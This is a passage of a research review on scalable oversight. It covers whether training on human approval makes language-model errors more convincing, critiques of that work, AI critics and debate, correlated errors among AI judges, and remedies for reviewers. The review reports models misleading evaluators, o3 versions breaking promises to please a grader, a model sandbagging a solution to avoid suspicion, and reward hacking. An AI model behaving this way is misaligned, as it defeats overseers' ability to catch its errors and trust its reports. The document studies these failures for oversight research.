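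Which errors disappear depends on the model's abilities as well as on pressure from raters. If a model can't detect how many mugs are in a picture, low ratings for wrong counts won't teach it to count them.

People use this argument to support three different claims. The first is that training removes strange errors first, which raises the share of errors that overseers miss even if no individual error gets harder to spot. The second is that training makes the remaining errors more convincing, so overseers accept wrong answers they would once have rejected. The third and strongest is that models learn to select errors that look human, which would require a model to predict, at least roughly, what overseers will accept and to act on that prediction.

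### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether training makes errors more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025). They had people judge answers a model gave before and after training, without telling them which version had produced each answer.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with rewards from one of two other models. The first imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the second was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

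The other task was to write short programs. In a pilot, evaluators had usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34. The reward approximated human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

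In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how their judgements changed. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

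| Task and reward | False approval rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The model got hardly any more accurate, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. After one kind of training, the evaluators in the reading task did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't putting in less effort. Most individual evaluators got worse, including nine of the ten programmers, although with so few people the programming result only just reached the usual standard of significance.

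In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. In one case it backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

A person reading at an ordinary speed can get through perhaps a fifth of such a passage in three minutes, so the evaluators often had to judge the argument without finding the relevant part of the text. People with an hour might have caught many more errors.

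### The dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training on the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the questions in 86% to 88% of cases. The code gave the reward models none of the story text.

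A model in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the model being trained can increase its reward only by sounding more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for that answer.

They then repaired one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

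Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text, but their own results don't quite support this. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern did not return. The older model or the way they prompted it must also have contributed. They did not test these separately because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors.

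The critics also did not repeat the human evaluation. Their repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training. Under the selection argument, errors should become rarer but harder to catch, so a large gain in accuracy isn't evidence against it. The critique does refute the impression that ordinary training, with the necessary information available, made the model more persuasive but no more accurate.

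The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but in an earlier version of the critique, posted in December 2025, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

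They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiments show how strong the effect is when developers use paid raters, and think the reported effects are probably much too large.

Wen and colleagues reply in the earlier version that they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate human judges who can't check a long text in a limited time. They point out that they never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive anyone, and that popular training software often shortens texts. They still call the result unintended deception, but accept that people could reasonably define it differently.

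The comparison with hurried judges is a fair defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions saw so little of it. Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and described its methods as standard. Because neither the model nor its judge could find out the truth, the reading results are best taken as evidence about an extreme case. That case could still become important if people have to judge work they have no practical way to check.

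### Confident writing and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested a simpler way for an error to become more convincing, through the tone of the text. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the tone, such as telling a model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who could look facts up online, then marked each text for several kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked some of the texts themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding texts in which the model refused the task.

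| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts seem to have had the most factual errors, but crowdworkers flagged the fewest in them, about one for every 11 that the researchers found. They flagged more than one for every two in the cautious texts. Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably checked only 50 to 60 texts of each kind, so the true error rates are uncertain. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, a tenfold gap between crowdworkers and researchers is hard to explain by chance.

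A separate group rated the texts for overall quality, and these ratings are closer to what developers use in training. More assertive texts scored higher (correlation 0.68). In an earlier part of the research, factual errors lowered the quality score only a little, while refusing to answer lowered it more than any other fault. On a question a model may get wrong, a confident guess would therefore usually score better than a refusal. This may help explain why later models in Zhou and colleagues' study gave plausible wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided.

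It is less certain that training makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, but those models differed from it in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They also found that one model combined high quality with a relatively modest tone, so high quality apparently doesn't require an assertive tone.

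*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found a similar trade-off. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On questions about products for sale, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Overseers may find it hard to count a vague claim as an error, so training on satisfaction ratings is especially unlikely to penalize vagueness.

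Developers may not be able to tell from the reward score that any of this is happening. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between texts, and Wu then secretly swapped some of their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also trained a reward model on corrupted preference data and used it to pick the best of several answers. With half of the preferences corrupted, it did no better than picking at random. This is expected, because reversing half of a set of two-way choices would leave no information in it. But the reward model's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

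There is reasonable evidence that the style people reward can also hide errors, and weaker evidence that ordinary training makes a model's errors much more convincing. The models in the experiments by Wen and Hosking are also small and several years old. Current models can answer far more questions correctly, which leaves fewer occasions for bluffing, but their wrong answers may also be more convincing.

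### Which errors disappear first

Wen and colleagues found that the programmers often began by looking for common errors, such as code that crashes when a list is very short. The trained model made fewer of these errors. In one problem, people in a queue pay for cinema tickets with notes of different values, and the program must work out whether the clerk can always give change. Evaluators quickly saw that the untrained model's program could crash by looking for entries outside the list. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't have this error. It passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator approved it.

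The untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. One of the trained model's programs passed every test evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's incorrect programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their tests.

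Reading past the end of a list is a very human programming mistake, so training in this experiment removed humanlike errors because evaluators knew to look for them. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that approval training will leave models with mostly humanlike errors. Training removes the errors overseers catch, which should include both glaring strange errors and the ordinary slips reviewers routinely check for. The errors that remain are those nobody thinks to check for, and some of them could be very strange.

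Wen and colleagues based this finding on examples and evaluators' explanations. They did not sort all the errors into types and count them before and after training, so the size of the change is unclear.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed the same kind of selection more deliberately. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions to school maths problems from wrong ones, and a much larger model to play two roles. They rewarded the larger model for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. After each round they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and started again.

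Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and steps that didn't follow. Later ones were sound except for one subtle flaw, such as an equation that misstated the problem. Human contractors found the later solutions harder to judge, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding came from a pilot with design flaws.

The sneaky model improved at hiding errors because the researchers rewarded it for being wrong. When they rewarded a model only for convincing the verifier, without assigning it a role, people's accuracy in judging its solutions did not change significantly from round to round. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF, but the result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence either way.

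Strange errors can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to raters. Neural translation systems produced fewer garbled sentences than the systems they replaced, even though their developers mainly trained them to imitate human translations. A model that learns from human text will pick up many human mistakes, and a more capable model will make fewer absurd ones. To show that overseers' verdicts remove strange errors first, researchers would have to classify one model's errors before and after it trained on those verdicts. They would also have to compare it with a copy that had the same amount of training on a different reward.

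### Do models choose their errors?

These experiments do not show that any model picked an error because people would overlook it. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had trained to write it on cue, but did little better than guessing on code from the model Wen and colleagues had trained. One would expect this result if their model had no internal plan to mislead anyone, although a better probe might have found signs of one.

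Recent models take into account how their work is scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They tested whether each version would follow its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, or its developers when the two conflicted.

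The grader usually rewards what the company's leaders want, so the researchers made the model believe that the two conflicted. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents describing the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that required the tool.

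A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a report, the late version also responded more strongly to what it believed the grader rewarded.

The researchers found a similar trend with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law, though the increase was uncertain on some tasks. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, which suggests the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everything it had read.

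A model that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader wants has one of the abilities it would need to choose errors that overseers accept. But breaking a promise is different from making a mistake, and the experiment didn't test what models believe human reviewers overlook. The model versions tested also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

Højmark and colleagues mention one case that comes closer. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But this was a single incident, and the model was hiding that it had cheated, so it is weak evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

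Researchers could adapt the o3 method to test directly whether models choose humanlike errors. They could convince one copy of a model that its reviewers check the arithmetic but never the references, convince another copy of the opposite, and give both reports that are too hard to complete properly. If the first copy made more mistakes in its references and the second made more in its arithmetic, the model would be placing its errors where it expected nobody to look. Until someone finds this pattern, that claim remains the least supported of the three.

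### Rewards that a computer can check

Developers now do much of their training with rewards that don't depend on human judgment. A program compares the model's final answer with a known one, runs its code against tests, or checks each step of a formal proof. If the check catches strange and plausible errors equally often, training should not favour the plausible ones.

Wen and colleagues' results support this. When they rewarded their models for correct answers, the models became more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgement. In the reading task, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded it for improving them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

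But the reward that made the programming errors harder to catch was also automatic. The computer ran two easy tests, and the model learned to pass them. A checkable reward removes the advantage of plausible errors only if the check covers those errors. People usually write the tests, and they tend to test for the mistakes they expect. The coding agent's program that merged back-to-back classes would have passed any tests that didn't include one class starting exactly when another ended.

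Many checks also look only at the final answer. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution got slower and less accurate at judging them. The problem was worst on questions the model often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful. Training a model this way may reduce its errors overall but make the remaining ones harder for overseers to find.

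Their remedy was the game with the small verifier. By the end, people could judge the helpful model's solutions as easily as they could at the start. The model also solved more problems than it had at the start, though fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers. The method worked with verifiers trained using about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the larger model, but not with much weaker verifiers or with one as strong as the model itself.

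A model can also come to treat passing an automatic check as a goal in itself. The grader in the o3 experiments was a program, and the later versions were willing to break a promise to satisfy it. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On one question of coding style, this version favoured the grader's supposed preference by a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

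Much work cannot be checked this way. A program can confirm that a case cited in a legal memo is real, but not that the memo gives good advice. It can check the dose in a message to a patient more easily than it can tell whether the doctor should have asked about another symptom. Here developers still depend on people's verdicts or on AI judges, which may miss the same errors as people if they were trained on those verdicts. Training against a small verifier does not solve the problem either, because Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers to train the verifier.

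## Whether AI assistance covers what people miss

When people can't reliably judge a model's output on their own, a developer can give them an AI helper, such as a critic or a pair of debating systems. Researchers usually report how much the helper raises overall accuracy. An overseer who misses plausible errors also needs to know which errors the helper finds, because a helper adds little if it only finds errors the overseer would have caught anyway.

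### Two checkers who miss the same things

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both of them miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% get through, and the second checker might as well not be there. In general,

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. The table shows how different helpers would do alongside a person who misses 30%.

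| Helper's miss rate | Which errors the helper misses | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Unrelated to the person's misses | 9% |
| 30% | Exactly the ones the person misses | 30% |
| 10% | Only ones the person also misses | 10% |
| 50% | Only ones the person catches | 0% |

When paired with a person, the helper that misses 10% of errors leaves slightly more uncaught than one that misses 30%, if the second helper's misses are unrelated to the person's. The first helper looks much better when each is tested alone.

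Two checkers' misses are unlikely to be completely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and each checker misses 10% of those, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each checker still misses 30% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each half, 13% of errors get past both, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

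### AI critics and where the bugs come from

An AI critic reads a question and an answer and comments on possible flaws for a person to consider. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to do this for code. The model is long out of date, but the research exposed a problem that still affects tests of AI reviewers. The results of these tests depend on where the bugs come from.

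The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked the programmers to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well. Other programmers from the same pool reviewed code without help. They typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did.

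McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, and people preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these to human ones 63% of the time. These natural bugs were easier for people to find than the inserted ones, as expected, because the collection included only bugs that a person had already caught. Neither set contained the natural bugs that people miss, which are the ones overseers most need help with. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

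Another test came closer to measuring help with natural misses. The researchers ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism, since CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did.

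AI critics didn't help significantly with difficult competition problems, where programmers had 20 minutes to tell a working solution from a faulty one without running either. The researchers suspect that the critics missed the same bugs the programmers did.

Inserted bugs can be easier for AI to catch than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI models on code for computer chips. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by AI, but only 9 of 504 bugs that researchers made by changing a single operation in correct versions of the same designs. A swapped symbol may stand out more than a bug that a model made while writing plausible code. McAleese and colleagues' inserted bugs were harder to catch because people chose them to be subtle. A reviewer's score on inserted bugs therefore predicts its performance on real work only if those bugs resemble the real ones.

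The models in *RTLReviewBench* had low miss rates, but they also rejected about 22% of the correct designs. An overseer who receives that many false alarms may start to dismiss accurate warnings too.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI assistant can find an error and still make the overseer's judgement worse on other outputs. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to fact-check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, chose evidence, reasoned about it and reached a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this people saw. They focused mainly on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about, because people working alone judged those more accurately than the assistant did.

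Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79%, and when the verdict was wrong, people did no worse than without help. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. The researchers had warned participants in several places that the material could mislead them.

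These results fit the example of the two checkers. People who see only evidence still have to judge for themselves, so their mistakes remain partly separate from the assistant's, while people who see a verdict tend to adopt it even when it is wrong.

The evidence no longer helped when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Showing people the assistant's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than working alone did.

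### Two models arguing before a judge

In debate, two AI systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is looking for its weaknesses. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer. According to a review in *Confirmation bias* (2025), as consultants get stronger, judges agree with them more and become less accurate.

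Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

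The improvement is encouraging for plausible errors, since a false belief the judge already holds is about as plausible as an error can be. But even after the debate, judges did only modestly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carries over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, though, showing people two opposing AI arguments about the same sentence had no clear effect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage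 points towards whichever side used them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes AI judges reject more wrong answers or accept more right ones, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show. The problems were programming tasks and visual puzzles with answers that a computer could check. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. In three of the five pairings of models and judges, adding the critic cut the false approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

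In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the gain, and the back-and-forth of debate added nothing measurable.

Elasky and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers into humanlike and strange ones. But the critic helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. That should work for any error that someone can turn into a visible failure. Only one of 12 programmers fixed the code that merged back-to-back classes, but most would probably have noticed the bug if a critic had shown them a class ending at ten merged with one starting at ten.

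A debate can't expose an error that neither debater notices. If two copies of one model misread the same chart, they may argue about what the chart means and never mention the misreading.

Debate may also improve the training signal. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained with debate exploit flaws in the reward less than models trained with standard AI feedback.

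### When models judge models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, since people are slow and expensive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how far models share mistakes. They adapted error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues' measure of shared mistakes. Their version no longer counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

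The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes resembled each other, even after the researchers adjusted for agreement by chance.

The researchers then had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model at 71% correct and a Llama model at 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

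Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes may explain it without any favouritism. A judge that has no answer key and would make the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Under either explanation, the judge approves the errors it shares with the model, so the effect on oversight is the same.

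Differences between models can also help in training. When the researchers trained a stronger model on a weaker one's labels, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weaker model's comments can also help: comments from a model that scored 40% on a set of competition maths problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%.

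Goel and colleagues studied only open-weight models that are now far behind the best ones, and their results are correlations. But later work has found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of quite different designs tended to be wrong on the same cases.

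Adding more judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which makes the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, the two checkers who each miss 30% of errors would together let through about 13%, instead of the 9% expected if they erred independently. Looking for contradictions between answers doesn't solve the problem either, because models that share a consistent false belief won't contradict each other, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

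A person and a model may make a better pair than two models, because people and models tend to fail on different questions, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. Jain and colleagues used such differences by having people judge only the sentences their AI rater was unsure about. The AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. Combining them raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people could see the AI's evidence.

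### Errors that leave nothing to point at

AI reviewers are particularly bad at noticing when something is missing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The AI systems found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made subtler ones, which required more deletions.

The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about whether the authors had reported every measure. None of the systems flagged the missing statements, although a careful reviewer would.

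The systems found different errors, since the pool did much better than its best member. But their misses were far from independent. If they had been independent, the chance that all 11 systems in Litvak's ranking would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates, about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. Some of the 11 were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap. Running one model three times found no additional errors.

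Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, or roughly seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but a human editor would have to check them all to find out. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) ran a similar test and got similar results. GPT-5.5 was again the best single model, finding 71.6% of the inserted errors, and the models together found 83.3%.

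Fox and colleagues measured AI judges' weakness at catching omissions more precisely, using notes of medical consultations. They paired correct notes with flawed versions in which they had removed, added or altered one fact. AI judges then scored each note using the transcript of the consultation. The table shows how often two of the judges scored the flawed note lower than the correct one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

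| Instructions to the AI judge | Fact added or altered | Fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports the note; answer yes or no, once | 88% | 50% |
| Check support and completeness; give a score, eight times | 94% | 63% |

In practice a judge sees one note at a time, which is harder. The second judge in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or asking more often changed how many notes judges flagged but did not make them much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

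The AI did better when Fox and colleagues changed its task to listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each was in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Both failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, for example when an examination finding was missing but the diagnosis still referred to it.

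The physicians who reviewed drafted messages for Biro and colleagues also missed omissions, catching only about a quarter to a third of them. Suppose a doctor misses 70% of omissions and uses the AI that catches 36.9% of them. If the two miss omissions independently, both would miss about 44%. An ordinary AI judge would hardly reduce the 70%, even though it might be very good at spotting an invented examination.

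People have an advantage over AI reviewers when they know what a document is for. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. About a quarter of human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of AI comments, while AI reviewers commented far more on formatting. When three AI reviewers examined changes that people had already reviewed, together they raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Many of those concerns were about whether a rule should exist, which an AI may have no way to judge from the file.

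In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of published papers, and some thought the AI was better at checking the code behind the results. Few human reviewers have time to read that code. An AI reviewer could therefore do the tedious checks that people skip, such as checking a routine calculation in a proof, while people ask what is missing.

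### Four remedies for human judges

General warnings about AI errors don't seem to be enough, since Jain and colleagues' participants followed wrong verdicts in spite of them. Specific information is more promising. Jain and colleagues cite research by Pinski and others suggesting that people and AI work better together when people have learned what each is good and bad at. The finding that programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed may also support this. Neither result shows that describing strange errors helps people find them. Any such description also goes out of date when a new version of the model makes different mistakes.

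A manager who secretly adds known errors to the work can measure how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 78%. To compare humanlike errors with strange ones, the manager needs to plant 100 of each kind.

Planting errors should also make reviewers more alert, because people need less evidence to report something that is common. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and 1% of the outputs they check are wrong. If missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct output, the best threshold is 99, and the reviewer catches about 10% of errors. If planting raises the share of wrong outputs to 10%, the threshold falls to 9 and the reviewer catches 46%, but the share of correct outputs they wrongly flag rises from about 0.05% to 1.8%. Real reviewers may adjust less than the theory predicts.

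In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) found such an effect in an AI reviewer that checked business briefs against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment included no people, so it only illustrates how expecting few errors can reduce checking.

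The choice of planted errors also matters. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment that planted bugs in AI code given to students, most of them small changes of the kind students might meet anyway. Reviewers who practise only on such errors have no reason to start looking for stranger ones, such as a physical examination recorded in the note of a phone call. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work is used.

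**Scoring errors by consequence.** Raters could score an error by what would happen if someone acted on the answer, and ignore how odd the mistake looks. Dreyfuss and Raux's ratings suggest that people can set the oddness aside, but raters need clear rules. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how serious each missing fact was, their grades agreed barely more than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Two clinicians who used the criteria gave the same grade as the AI in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

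The consequences of errors can also guide how much to check. In Lijo's model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to fix if it is missed, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain one. All of this corrects the penalty for errors that people have already found, but doesn't help anyone notice an error.

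**Slow, thorough expert review** of a random sample of approved outputs can find errors that nobody thought to look for. The other remedies can't, because they depend on someone knowing what the errors are like. The drawback is that this review requires many checks. If an expert finds no errors in *k* outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *k*, at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below 0.85% takes 352 drafts without an error.

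The sample has to include outputs that look fine. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and their figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences. These errors were roughly three-quarters of those left in their most accurate system. If the experts recognised such errors, they would probably have found about 15 in a random sample of 200 high-confidence ratings.

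### Should AI errors be more humanlike?

Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more humanlike mistakes. The best argument for this is that people would know where to look for the mistakes. People already expect an AI to fail on what they find hard, and they choose its tasks accordingly. If its failures followed that pattern, these expectations would be right, and the checks that hospitals and offices have built around human mistakes would also work for AI. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment found the aid with humanlike errors more predictable.

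The argument against making AI errors humanlike is that overseers are poor at checking a system that misses the same things they do. Participants in the same experiment accepted wrong advice far more often from the humanlike aid. Jain and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and others showing that a human and an AI together can outperform either alone when their errors are sufficiently unrelated. Making their errors more alike would lose some of that benefit. Rewarding mistakes that seem reasonable to raters could also select for mistakes that raters fail to notice.

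Which side is right depends partly on why overseers miss errors. The reviewer described earlier expects a system to fail on 1% of easy items and 19% of hard ones. The table shows what share of errors this reviewer would catch if the system failed on 10% of both kinds, and if it failed at the humanlike rates the reviewer expects. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, the system makes the same number of errors in both cases.

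| Reviewer's sensitivity | Errors unrelated to human difficulty | Humanlike errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on all items | 35% | 58% |
| 4 on easy items, 1 on hard items | 49% | 20% |

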